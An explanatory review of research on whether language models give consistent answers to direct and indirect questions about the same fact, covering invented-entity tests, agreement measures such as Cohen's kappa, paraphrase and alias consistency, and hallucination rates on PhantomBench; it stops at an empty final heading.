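# Consistency of language model knowledge across direct and indirect questions

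## What counts as a direct and an indirect question

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. A model may state a fact correctly when asked for it outright, but contradict it or fail to answer when a question asks about the same fact from another direction. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that can name the club where the band Oasis played its first gig, the Boardwalk, but cannot name the band that played its first gig there.

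Sahu, Cogswell and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Large Language Models with Conceptual Consistency*, ask whether a model that answers "yes" to "Are mountains tall?" knows what a mountain is. The only way to find out from its answers is to ask it something else about mountains. Researchers therefore compare answers to direct and indirect questions. A direct question names an entity or concept and asks for the fact itself, such as what the thing is. An indirect question asks for a property, a relation or a consequence, and its correct answer depends on the same fact.

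### One invented bird

Suppose an experimenter makes up a bird, the velmick, and writes a short description of it. The velmick is a small brown bird that lives in raised bogs. It breeds only in Estonia, eats sedge seeds and lines its nest with snail shells. The experimenter can write many different questions based on this description.

| Question | Kind | Right answer, given the description |
|---|---|---|
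| What is a velmick? | Direct | A small brown bird of raised bogs |
| Does the velmick exist? | Existence | Yes, if the description is true |
| What does a velmick eat? | Attribute | Sedge seeds |
| Does a velmick have feathers? | Inherited property | Yes, because it is a bird |
| Which bird lines its nest with snail shells? | Reverse | The velmick |
| What is the capital of the country where the velmick breeds? | Two-hop | Tallinn |
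| If Estonia protected the velmick by law, could a landowner freely drain a bog where it nests? | Consequence | Probably not |

The description includes the seeds and the shells but not feathers or Tallinn. To answer "feathers", a model has to apply general knowledge about birds. To answer "Tallinn", it has to connect two facts through Estonia, which the question doesn't name. This is called a two-hop question, and Estonia is its bridge entity. The question about the law requires much more, including some understanding of what legal protection does.

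Whether a question is direct depends on which fact it tests. "What does a velmick eat?" is a direct test of the sentence about sedge seeds but an indirect test of whether the model has learned what a velmick is.

The order of the two items in a fact also matters. For a fact learned as "A has relation R to B", the forward question gives A and asks for B ("With what does the velmick line its nest?"), while the reverse question gives B and asks for A.

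All the answers in the table change if the model was never given the description. The correct answer is then "I know of no such bird." "What does a velmick eat?" becomes misleading because it presumes that velmicks exist, while "Does the velmick exist?" does not. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built a test of more than 60,000 invented terms and names around this contrast.

### What a model answers from

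Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, so that the model gives a higher probability to the word that comes next in a text. After training, the model cannot look up the texts it was trained on. When it answers a question without help from the prompt or a search tool, it uses the knowledge in its weights, which researchers call parametric knowledge.

Experimenters usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (velmick, breeds in, Estonia). Sahu and colleagues took triples from ConceptNet, a database of common-sense relations, and fitted them into sentence templates, so that (book, used for, school) became the ungrammatical "Are book used for school?" Facts in natural text seldom fit this form so neatly. Calderon and colleagues, who drew their facts from Wikipedia, define a fact more loosely, as a proposition that links two entities. They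 treat whichever entity appears first in the source text as the subject, so the order of the entities in the article determines which question counts as the reverse one.

An experimenter can tell a model about the velmick in two ways. The first is to paste the description into the prompt, but this tests how well the model reasons over text it has been given. To test memory, the experimenter has to change the model's weights. Fine-tuning does this by further training an already trained model on a smaller set of texts, here texts about the velmick. One elaborate version, synthetic document fine-tuning, uses many generated documents (encyclopedia entries, field notes, news items) that all treat the velmick as real.

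A model can also write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. If asked for the capital, it might first write that the velmick breeds in Estonia, which leaves only an ordinary question about Estonia. A model that must answer immediately has to identify Estonia internally and use it without writing it down.

### Other uses of the word "direct"

Papers use "direct" in several conflicting senses. Calderon and colleagues call a question direct when its answer is the object of the fact (a forward question in the terms above), and they use "direct recall" to mean recall without a chain of thought. Jung and Gonen use "directly" for asking whether a thing exists. In Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, a model instructed to answer "directly" must leave out any written reasoning. In what follows, "direct" describes only a question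 that names a thing and asks for the fact itself. The terms for the other senses are "forward question", "existence question" and "answering without chain of thought".

### Why people's answers hang together, and why a model's need not

*Semantic Memory Redux*, a set of experiments on human memory by Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic, gives the example of a friend who has bought a new kind of dog called a muffelet. You have never heard the word, yet you assume at once that the animal has four legs, breathes and probably barks. You must have inferred these properties from what you know about dogs, since you had nothing stored about muffelets.

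This ability was the design goal of one of the first computer models of human memory, described in *Semantic Memory* (Quillian, 1966). Quillian wanted a memory that could answer questions nobody had anticipated when the information was stored. He contrasted it with an earlier project, Synthex, which stored verbatim text and an index of every word. Synthex could retrieve statements that might be relevant, but it could not in general answer by inference. The worry about language models involves a similar contrast, although their weights are neither an index nor a network like Quillian's.

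People who learn to pair one image with another also form the reverse association. In *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training*, Navarro and Wasserman (2025) taught volunteers which of two images to choose when a third, the sample, appeared. On some trials, the wrong choice was an image they had learned to pair with the sample in the opposite direction. Volunteers found these trials harder than the rest, even when a one-second gap separated the sample from the choices. The trials should have been no harder if people learned pairings in one direction only. Pigeons in an earlier experiment by the same researchers showed no such effect.

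Still, human memory is not perfectly organized. In four experiments, Murphy and colleagues taught people invented hierarchies of categories and looked for the delay expected when someone reasons up through several levels. They found it only in the last experiment, and concluded that people can retrieve information by such inference but avoid it when possible. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, describe Jack, who cannot name the person in apartment 23-H but, on hearing the name Beatrice Ogden, replies at once that she lives there. People's answers are therefore usually, but not always, consistent, and failing one reverse question does not distinguish a model from a person.

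There is less reason to expect coherence from a language model. Training rewards each prediction separately. Training on "the velmick eats sedge seeds" raises the probability of "sedge seeds" after "the velmick eats", but nothing in the training objective requires "the velmick" to become more likely after "the bird that eats sedge seeds is the". The training text also contradicts itself. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points to this when it doubts that models ought to be logically coherent. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) makes some coherence a condition for saying that a model represents anything as true. It draws on the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis, who held that a creature has beliefs only if they largely cohere. Both positions can be right, since a model may have no obligation to be coherent, but we may still be wrong to say it believes velmicks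 are birds if it denies that they have feathers.

In experiments, training produces more coherence than the training objective alone would suggest. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, mixed sentences about eight made-up entities into the ordinary training text of models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. Shared properties sorted the entities into nested categories that no sentence named. The researchers then gave one entity a new property. For that entity's closest relative, the models predicted the new property more strongly than properties taught for entities in other categories. This difference vanished when the researchers removed the shared properties. Next-word prediction can therefore produce some inference from category by itself, but larger models generally showed less of it when the amount of text was held fixed.

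In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked a range of models about 500 cases in three fields, including kidney disease screening, using 16 differently framed prompts for each case. A single number representing degree of belief predicted the most capable models' answers well across all the framings, but it predicted weaker models' answers much less well. This is good evidence that coherence improves with capability. However, the models were given the patient's data, so the result does not settle whether they are equally consistent about facts drawn from their weights.

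### Four explanations of a mismatch

A model fine-tuned on text about the velmick might correctly answer that it is a bird that lines its nest with snail shells, but then fail to name the velmick when asked which bird uses snail shells. There are four possible explanations.

The simplest explanation is that a needed fact is missing from the weights. This is unlikely for the snail shells, which the model has just mentioned, but often plausible for a two-hop question. A model that has learned where the velmick breeds but not the capital of Estonia will fail a question that requires both facts. More training text or a larger model should help.

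Alternatively, the model may store the knowledge in separate pieces that do not connect. The weights might hold a link from "velmick" to "snail shells" but no link back. They might also hold "velmick, Estonia" and "Estonia, Tallinn" in forms the model cannot combine. Balesni and colleagues suspect something like this, because learning to produce "Estonia" as an answer does not teach a model to use it as the starting point for a second lookup. Sobotka and colleagues' result on model size may have a similar cause. Larger models memorised the individual facts faster, which perhaps left less pressure to organise them by category.

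A third possibility is that the model has stored the whole fact but the question fails to retrieve it. Elga and Rayo compare a phone book with a reverse phone book, which lists the same entries sorted by number. Only the reverse phone book lets you quickly find out who has a given number. Calderon and colleagues test for this kind of failure by separating encoding, whether the weights hold a fact at all, from recall, whether a given question retrieves it. To test encoding, they show the model the original Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer would appear. The fact counts as encoded if the model supplies it in most of its gradable attempts, either by continuing the text or by answering a question placed at the end of it. The fact counts as known if the model correctly answers four questions without that passage, two forward and two reverse. Fixing a recall failure requires a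 better way of using what the weights already hold, and more facts would not help.

The second and third explanations are hard to tell apart from a model's answers alone. Elga and Rayo describe a subject by a table that lists which information is available under which kind of prompting, and they deliberately leave open the mechanism behind it. Questioning a model can fill in such a table, but it can't show whether a blank cell is due to a broken link or a bad cue. Some researchers therefore use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from the model's internal activations. But Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022), in *COMPS*, point out that being an animal and being able to breathe are perfectly correlated in the usual data, so a probe will give the same result for both even if the model's grasp of the two differs.

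The last explanation is that the test itself is faulty. Sahu and colleagues found that some models, especially small ones, answered "yes" so often that they could outscore larger models on questions whose right answer was always "yes". They added matching questions with the answer "no", and polled the models on five wordings of each question with seven pairs of answer words. Answer keys can also be wrong. Misra and colleagues report that a widely used list of properties, which volunteers wrote down for everyday concepts, includes "can breathe" for only 6 of 152 animals. Earlier studies treated every unlisted property as false, so a model that correctly said the other 146 could breathe was marked wrong. The method used to score agreement between answers can also create or hide a mismatch.

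### Why experimenters invent things, and what it costs

Questions about real things are hard to classify as direct or indirect without knowing what was in the model's training data. If a model correctly answers "Yoko Ono" when asked who the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" is, it may have combined two facts, or the answer may have appeared in a single sentence on a web page it was trained on. Psychologists met the same problem when testing people. Murphy and colleagues note that somebody may well have memorised that killer whales breathe air, but hardly anyone has memorised that robins do, so the first question may test recall while the second usually tests inference.

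Using an invented entity prevents a model from relying on a memorised answer. Misra and colleagues present models with sentences such as "A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly", where a model can connect "wug" to flight only through "robin". *DERELAB* (2026), a test of reasoning with rules that have exceptions, uses made-up words for the same reason. A model that answers "Tallinn" to the question about the velmick cannot have memorised that answer, though it could have guessed.

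An invented name can itself give away the answer. If the experimenter had called the bird a "bogfinch", a model could infer that it has feathers without using the description. For this reason, *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) uses an artificial tag instead of a pronounceable invented word, though this makes the text unlike anything people write. It is also hard to be sure that an invented thing does not exist. Jung and Gonen kept only names with no match in a collection of 3.4 billion documents, but a web search of a sample still flagged 4.6% as existing.

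A more serious drawback is that models learn invented facts in an unusual way. Sobotka and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are small, balanced and free of exceptions, unlike real ones. Balesni and colleagues show how much the set-up can affect a result. They fine-tuned models on invented marriages and birthplaces, then asked for the birthplace of a character's spouse. Without chain of thought, the models scored at chance, although they knew each fact separately. When only the first fact was invented (a made-up person's favourite programming language, say) and the second was a real fact about that language, one of the same models reached about 20%. Someone who ran only the first experiment might have concluded that models cannot combine two facts without writing them down.

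Long-tail facts, which concern real things that seldom appear in the training text, offer a compromise. Models learn them in the ordinary way, and also seem to treat rare and invented things alike. Jung and Gonen compared how often models declined to answer questions about each, over 64 combinations of model, question type and data set. They found a correlation of 0.78 between rare and invented things, against 0.31 between common and invented things. That supports using the velmick as a stand-in for an obscure real bird when testing whether a model admits ignorance. It is weaker support for using the velmick to test inference. Using the real bird also brings back the earlier doubt, since a correct answer may rest on a single web page in the training text.

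## How agreement between answers is measured

Suppose an experimenter asks a model 100 pairs of yes/no questions, each pair about a different animal. For the velmick, the direct question is "Is a velmick a bird?" and the indirect one is "Does a velmick have feathers?" The right answer is "no" half the time, to guard against a bias toward "yes". The model's answers fall into four groups.

| | Indirect right | Indirect wrong | Total |
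|---|---|---|---|
| Direct right | 74 | 16 | 90 |
| Direct wrong | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of pairs in which both answers are right or both are wrong. It can be high for an accurate model even if the two answers are independent. Here the model answers 90% of the direct questions and 80% of the indirect ones correctly. If its answers were independent, both would be right in 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of pairs and both wrong in 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, so they would agree in 74% of pairs. The model's raw agreement is 78%, only four percentage points higher.

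Cohen's kappa expresses this comparison as a single number. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the largest amount of agreement beyond chance that was possible:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.78 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.15

Kappa is 1 when answers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as independent answers would. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) used kappa to compare the errors of people and image-recognition networks, because two observers who are both usually right will agree on most images even if they have nothing else in common. *Mind the instructions* (2023) used it to compare a language model's predictions before and after a change to the prompt.

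The two accuracies also limit how much raw agreement can vary. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026), which compares models with compressed copies of themselves, proves that the share of items both models get right cannot exceed the lower accuracy or fall below the sum of the two accuracies minus 1. With accuracies of 90% and 80%, both answers are right in 70% to 80% of pairs, so raw agreement is between 70% and 90%. Any model with these accuracies would look fairly consistent, and 78% is in the lower half of the range.

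The conditional failure rate comes closer to the original puzzle. It is the share of items with a correct direct answer for which the model's indirect answer was wrong. Here that is 16 out of 90, or about 18%. The potemkin rate is a measure of this kind for concepts that a model can define but misapplies. With yes/no questions, the conditional failure rate probably understates the problem, because a model that fails to retrieve a fact and guesses will be right about half the time. The 16 observed failures may therefore come with about 16 lucky guesses, which would put the true rate nearer 36%.

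When almost every item gets the same mark, chance agreement is so high that kappa can fall to zero or below even if raters agree on most items. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), raters agreed on 13 of 14 models and kappa was still 0.00. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports a kappa of −0.11 alongside 78.6% exact agreement. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) reports an alternative next to kappa, which is twice the raw agreement minus 1. It gives 0.56 for the 100 pairs above. This measure is reasonable for human raters, since two raters who both pass nearly everything really do agree, but it is a poor test of whether two answers depend on the same stored fact, because it counts agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Still, a low kappa from a very accurate model is weak evidence of inconsistency, since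 there are few errors to compare.

Kappa can also overstate consistency. Suppose half the questions are about famous things, where the model gets 70% of both kinds of question right, and half are about obscure things, where it gets 10% right. Even if its answers to the two kinds are independent within each half, kappa over the whole set is about 0.38, because the model tends to get both answers right for famous items and both wrong for obscure ones. A positive kappa may therefore show only that some items are easier than others. Publishing all four counts separately for easy and hard items helps.

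### Why a shared error says more than a shared success

A model may answer "Estonia" when asked where the velmick breeds and "Tallinn" when asked for the capital of the country where it breeds. It may have used one stored fact for both answers, or it may have learned them from separate texts. Correct answers don't show which, because accurate texts agree with each other anyway. If the model instead answers "Latvia" and "Riga", it more likely used one mistaken fact stored in its weights for both, because two separate texts are unlikely to contain matching mistakes.

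Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024) make this argument in *From Form(s) to Meaning* about questions in different languages and wordings. They had GPT-3.5 translate or paraphrase each question itself, so that both versions should have meant the same thing to the model, and then compared its answers. The model was always more consistent when its original English answer was right than when it was wrong. The gap was smaller when they asked the identical English question twice, which can produce different answers because the model's choice of words is partly random. They conclude that the model had probably learned some of its right answers separately for each version.

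They also found more direct evidence of this in questions about writers' birth years and companies' headquarters, where the model generally did relatively better when the language of the question matched the country concerned. Asked in Dutch about Dutch writers, it scored almost 4 percentage points above its average for those writers across five languages. If the model had stored each birth year once, in a form it could use in any language, the language of the question should not have mattered.

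A shared error is weaker evidence when it has another likely explanation. It may be a misconception common enough to appear in many texts and languages. It may also be a default answer, such as Paris whenever the model is unsure of a French city, which the model will give however the question is worded. Specific, unusual errors are therefore better evidence. Both answers must also contain the same error, and scoring them only as "right" or "wrong" doesn't record whether they do. Yes/no questions allow only one wrong answer, so the four pairs above in which both answers were wrong provide almost no evidence about storage.

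### Disagreement when the fact asked for stays the same

A model may fail an indirect question only because the wording is different. Before attributing the failure to poor inference, we need to know how often the model's answers change when a question is reworded but still asks for the same fact.

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) ran the first large test using paraphrases, in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. They wrote 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations. Each pattern had a blank for the answer, as in "Homeland premiered on ___" and its paraphrase "Homeland originally aired on ___". They tested BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, small models of the time that fill in missing words, and let them choose only from a list of plausible answers. They measured consistency on the 31 relations that allow a single right answer. The best model, a large version of BERT,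 gave the same answer to two paraphrases 61.1% of the time. It was right 48.1% of the time on one standard wording, but on every wording only 29.5% of the time. Its consistency was 65.2% for facts it got right in at least one wording and 48.1% for the rest.

Elazar and colleagues also scored a trivial program that always gives the most common answer for a relation, an extreme case of the default-answer problem. It was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate. Correcting for chance would not reveal the problem, because the program is either right on every paraphrase of a question or wrong on every one, so kappa would be 1.

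Ohmer and colleagues' experiment shows how much of the disagreement between a model's answers is random. On questions about Olympic downhill medallists, GPT-3.5 was 88.9% consistent when they repeated the identical question and 61.5% consistent when they paraphrased it. Its conflicting answers usually named other medallists from the same race or winners of other competitions.

Newer models do better, but their accuracy scores don't reveal much of the remaining instability. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems, with random sampling turned off. GPT-4.1 was right on 38.3% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and its most common verdict across paraphrases was right on 38.4%. Yet that verdict differed from the verdict on the original wording for 14%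 of the questions, with gains and losses almost cancelling out. Across all models and question sets, this figure reached 23%, and up to 47% of paraphrase sets contained conflicting verdicts. On the factual questions, some of these conflicts are between a wrong answer and a refusal to answer, which is less inconsistent than a conflict between right and wrong. Within the Qwen 3 family, larger models were steadier, and so were models that wrote out a chain of thought.

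Faghih and colleagues treat a right answer to at least one paraphrase of a question as a sign that the model knows the answer. By this standard, some models knew the answers to an extra 30% of questions. The standard is probably too generous, because each extra wording gives the model another chance to guess correctly. Their attempt to recover this knowledge by having models paraphrase each question before answering supports this doubt. GPT-3.5's right answers on SimpleQA rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% as it declined to answer less often. The opposite standard counts only questions that a model gets right in every wording. Calderon and colleagues are similarly strict and count a fact as known only if the model answers four questions correctly.

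#### A different name for the same thing

Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, changed only the name used in each question. They took alternative names from Wikipedia's redirects, which send a reader who types "NYT" to the article on The New York Times. Their data set, RedirectQA, has 15,888 pairs of questions built from 14,672 facts. One question in each pair uses the article's title and the other uses an alternative name. For example, the language model Pythia-12B correctly answered that David Guetta is a DJ but called him an actor when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back.

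All 13 models changed some of their answers when a name was written differently. They handled changes of spelling, accents or punctuation best, and alternative names and abbreviations worst. Common errors such as misspellings generally fell in between. Initials were especially hard. The models sometimes failed with the article's title but succeeded with the alternative name.

Nishida and colleagues published enough counts from a pilot test of Pythia-12B to calculate all the measures. The table shows them alongside the 100 yes/no pairs from the start of this section.

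| | 100 yes/no pairs | Pythia-12B, title and alternative name (14,489 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 74% | 30% |
| Only the first right | 16% | 19% |
| Only the second right | 6% | 4% |
| Both wrong | 4% | 47% |
| Raw agreement | 78% | 76% |
| Kappa | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| Conditional failure rate | 18% | 40% |

The two models have almost the same raw agreement, but their kappa and conditional failure rate differ greatly. Pythia's correct answers fall on the same facts far more often than chance would predict, yet when the name changes it misses 40% of the facts it had answered correctly. It would therefore look like the more consistent model if a researcher reported only kappa, and the less consistent if they reported only the conditional failure rate.

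A model may fail a question about Jack Back that it can answer about David Guetta because it has not learned that they are the same person, rather than because the fact is hard to retrieve. When Nishida and colleagues asked Pythia-12B whether pairs of names referred to the same thing, it scored 52%, where guessing would score 50%. Still, models do not seem to store facts entirely separately for each name. For all ten models whose training text the researchers could search, accuracy rose with how often the text mentioned the entity under any name, even after they controlled for how often it used the name in the question. The correlations were weak, at 0.14 for Pythia-12B.

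#### An entity introduced through a short story

Liu, Xiong and Schütze (2026), in *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models*, put the same question in a short scene. For example, they described a character arriving in Germany and heading for the political capital, then asked which city the character was going to, instead of asking directly for Germany's capital. They tested nine models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on 1,742 facts in five languages.

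The scenes generally lowered accuracy, but the effect varied widely by relation. In English, Gemma-3-12B's accuracy on capitals fell from 92.6% to 80.4%. In the scenes, it missed 43 of the roughly 311 capitals it had named when asked directly, a conditional failure rate of 14%. LLaMA-8B's rate was about 4%. Accuracy on continents hardly fell, perhaps because there are so few possible answers. Qwen-8B's accuracy on people's citizenship rose from 78.3% to 85.0% when the scene described a border guard looking at the person's documents.

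The scoring rule may explain part of the drop. Liu and colleagues counted an answer as right only if the model's output began with the expected word, so a reply that started "She goes to" would fail even if the right city came next. Such replies are more likely after a scene than after a bare question, although the three worked examples in each prompt should have made them less common.

#### A short answer and a long one

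A model may also fail to give a fact correctly when it has to give several at once. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, tested 16 models with 1 to 12 billion weights. Their test, SLAQ, covers 600 Wikipedia topics, half of them among the most viewed and half among the least. For each topic, they asked five short questions separately and then one long question that required all five facts.

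Most models got 30% to 50% of the facts right, and nearly all did better on the short questions than on the long ones. For nearly every model, the short and long answers were either both right or both wrong on 73% to 78% of facts. Much of this agreement came from facts the model got wrong both times. SLAQ counts two wrong answers as aligned even when they differ, so this agreement does not show that a model has stored a single mistake.

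To separate shared success from shared failure, Obaid ul Islam and colleagues added a signed score, which gives +1 to a fact that is right both times, −1 to one that is wrong both times and 0 to the rest. The average score ranged from −0.01 to −0.51. But this average always equals the accuracy on short questions plus the accuracy on long questions minus 1, so it adds no information beyond the two accuracies. Kappa is more informative. If a model is right 40% of the time on both kinds of question, chance agreement is 52%, and an observed agreement of 75% gives a kappa of about 0.48. That is well above zero, though the mix of famous and obscure topics would by itself produce some agreement beyond chance.

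Within the long answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. After four right answers in a row, however, accuracy was 57%, against a baseline of 30%. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues see this as momentum within the answer. Differences in difficulty between topics would produce the same pattern, because the five facts about an easy topic are all likely to be easy.

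### Building a set of invented facts

A test built on invented facts is only as good as its names, training sentences, questions and marking.

The first step is to invent names. Liu and colleagues asked a chatbot for candidate names for their characters and kept only those that never occurred in several large collections of text. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) used a program that generates names from letter statistics, then removed matches using databases, a model and web searches. Often only half of a fact is invented. For example, in *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), the capital of the invented country Kalindor is Nowy Targ, a real Polish town. To measure the effect of real names, *SynthWorlds* (2025) provides two collections of documents with the same sentences and about 161,000 facts, one with real names and the other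 with invented ones.

Next, the experimenter states each fact in several ways, so that the model learns more than one string of words. *The Future of Facts* (2026) does this for facts such as which invented drug cures an invented disease. The test then asks what the cure is, whether the right drug is the cure, and whether a wrong drug is. The last question identifies models that say "yes" to everything. The training text contains only the statements and none of the test questions, so a right answer cannot be a memorised reply.

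Paraphrases also need checking, because a small change in a question's meaning can make a model look inconsistent. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) instructs the model that writes the paraphrases to add no facts and to keep the answer's name in the same form. Faghih and colleagues discarded paraphrases that shared too many words with the original, then used one model to judge whether the two questions asked for the same thing and another to test whether each implied the other. Human checks of about 1,250 pairs gave 92% to 98% agreement, depending on the question set.

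In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) built a dataset designed to look more like ordinary web pages. GPT-4o first wrote short premises for invented events, then a sheet of people, places and other details for each event. From each sheet it wrote documents in five styles, including news articles, encyclopedia entries and blog posts, and then wrote questions about each document. To remove questions that anyone could guess, the researchers had GPT-4o answer every question twice, once with the document and once without. Their multiple-choice tests used only questions that GPT-4o could not answer without the document.

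This filter was not enough. Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained models on the documents for two thirds of the events, mixed with ordinary web text, and held back the rest. Accuracy rose almost as much on questions about the held-back events as on questions about the events in training. The models had apparently learned what this kind of fiction is like, which helped them choose plausible answers. GPT-4o could not have revealed this problem because it had never trained on the documents. An experimenter who only compared scores before and after training would have mistaken much of the gain for learned facts, so the fair comparison is with questions about held-back events.

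The simplest way to mark thousands of answers is to search them for the expected words. Nishida and colleagues accepted any answer containing one of the listed names for the right entity, which allows for synonyms but still misses names that are not on the list. Other researchers use a second language model as the grader. In SLAQ, Gemini 2.5 Flash's grades matched a human marker's on 92.0% of short answers and 94.8% of long ones.

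Even with those figures, a grading error on either answer can distort the comparison. If the human was always right and the grader's errors on the two answers were independent, a perfectly consistent model would still appear to disagree with itself on about 12% of facts. SLAQ measured disagreement of 22% to 27%. The grader's errors are probably not independent, since a confusing question may mislead it in the same way twice. The true effect of grading errors is therefore likely to be smaller. A human could measure it directly by marking both answers for a sample of facts.

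## Asking whether an invented thing exists and asking about its attributes

Jung and Gonen made up the name "Delta Air train crash" for PhantomBench, and no such crash happened. The question "Where did the Delta Air train crash happen?" assumes that it did. Linguists call this kind of assumption a presupposition, and *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) explains that particular words or sentence structures trigger it. A model can answer "Did the Delta Air train crash happen?" with "no", but to respond properly to the "where" question, it has to reject the presupposition.

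Almost every question presupposes something. *What Makes a Good Query?* (2026) gives a language model rules for labelling questions that carry a hidden assumption. The label applies to "Who is the king of France now?" but not to "Who wrote Pride and Prejudice?", which assumes only that the book exists. Leaving out assumptions of existence is sensible for ordinary questions, but they are the ones that matter when a question uses an invented name.

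### Matched questions about real and invented things

*Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early test, UnknownBench. Its first part has 2,078 questions about invented animals, sports, foods, countries and medicines, and 2,072 questions about real ones, built from the same templates. The questions about real things are a control, since a model that refused every question would otherwise get a perfect score. The second part asks about false relations between real things. For the third, the researchers replaced one noun in each of 3,000 ordinary questions with an invented word.

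Across all three parts, GPT-4 refused 65.1% of the unanswerable questions and 12.1% of the answerable ones. Before chat training, the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 refused both kinds at nearly the same rate, 7.4% and 7.1%. After chat training, it refused 25.5% of the unanswerable questions and 10.1% of the answerable ones. Models therefore seem to learn much of this behaviour during chat training. But Liu and colleagues did not compare these answers with answers about existence, so we can't tell from their results whether GPT-4 would have denied the existence of the things it described.

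### PhantomBench

Jung and Gonen asked both kinds of question about the same invented things. They started from lists of real medical, scientific and legal terms, and of real festivals, elections, disasters and creative works. To make a new term, their program joined parts of different words into new words, then used these to replace half the words in a real term. For example, it combined "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then changed "nuclear chemistry" to "entermolecule chemistry". To make a new name, it attached a common pattern such as "Battle for" to a rarer phrase from the same category, such as "Wagner".

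This produced 109,573 candidates. The researchers discarded the 31,001 that appeared in Dolma, their collection of 3.4 billion documents, in any of four styles of capitalisation. They then thinned out the most common name patterns, which left 36,901 terms and 25,510 names. Two raters gave a sample of the invented names an average of 2.6 out of 5 for sounding like one specific thing, compared with 3.6 for rare real names.

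The main prompts ask whether the thing exists, what it means, when it began or happened, and where. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each reply abstained, either by admitting ignorance, doubting the premise or suggesting that the user meant something else. Any other reply counted as a hallucination, or made-up answer. For an existence question, a hallucination is a reply confirming that the thing is real.

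Six models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered the full set. On average, they said an invented thing existed 16.2% of the time and made up a meaning for one 33.4% of the time. Averaging the published results in the same way gives 22.0% for dates and 28.7% for places.

The table shows how often seven models gave each kind of made-up answer about 1,060 invented terms. Jung and Gonen tested 23 models in all, most of them on smaller sets.

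| Model | Confirmed existence | Gave a meaning | Gave a date | Gave a place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11% | 51% | 6% | 22% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 5% | 9% | 4% | 3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 20B (brief reasoning) | 4% | 55% | 55% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 40% | 22% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% | 14% | 27% |

These totals don't show how a model answered all four questions about any one term, but they do set a minimum for how often its answers conflicted. GPT-OSS 20B gave a place for 73% of the terms but confirmed the existence of only 4%, so it gave places for at least 69% of the terms without confirming that they existed. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the minimum is 35% for meanings and 21% for places.

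Llama 3.1 8B shows the opposite pattern for dates and places. It confirmed the existence of 14% of the terms but gave dates for only 1%, so it confirmed at least 13% without giving a date. These answers don't contradict each other, because people also know many words without knowing when they originated.

The figures for meanings are the hardest to interpret. "Levamisole dermatitis" does not appear in Dolma, but levamisole is a drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a reader could work out the phrase's rough meaning. If a model gave that meaning without presenting it as a guess, the judge would count the answer as a hallucination. Dates and places are better evidence, because a reader can seldom infer them from the parts of a name.

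Larger models were not reliably better. Llama 3.3 70B confirmed fewer invented terms than Llama 3.1 8B but explained almost twice as many, although the two models also belong to different releases. In the Qwen 3 family, made-up answers generally became rarer up to 14 billion parameters and then more common at 32 billion. Specialist training had mixed effects. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma 3 4B, gave made-up answers about invented medical terms 47% of the time, against 90% for the original. SaulLM, a legal model based on Mistral 7B, gave made-up answers about invented legal terms 90% of the time, against 64% for the original.

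GPT-OSS 20B's rate for places fell from 73% to 44% when it could reason for longer. With the longer reasoning, however, it finished only 25% of its answers about places before reaching the length limit, and the 44% covers only those answers. The terms in them may have been easier to reject, so this is weak evidence that longer reasoning helped.

Low rates can also reflect a general tendency to abstain. The models that abstained most often on invented things, including Llama 3.1 8B, also tended to abstain more often on common real things. Abstaining replies can also be inaccurate. Jung and Gonen checked 64 of them by hand and found that 11 contained a false claim about something else. Mistral 7B, for example, wrote that the Delta Air train crash was not widely known, then described a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport.

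#### Counting contradictions pair by pair

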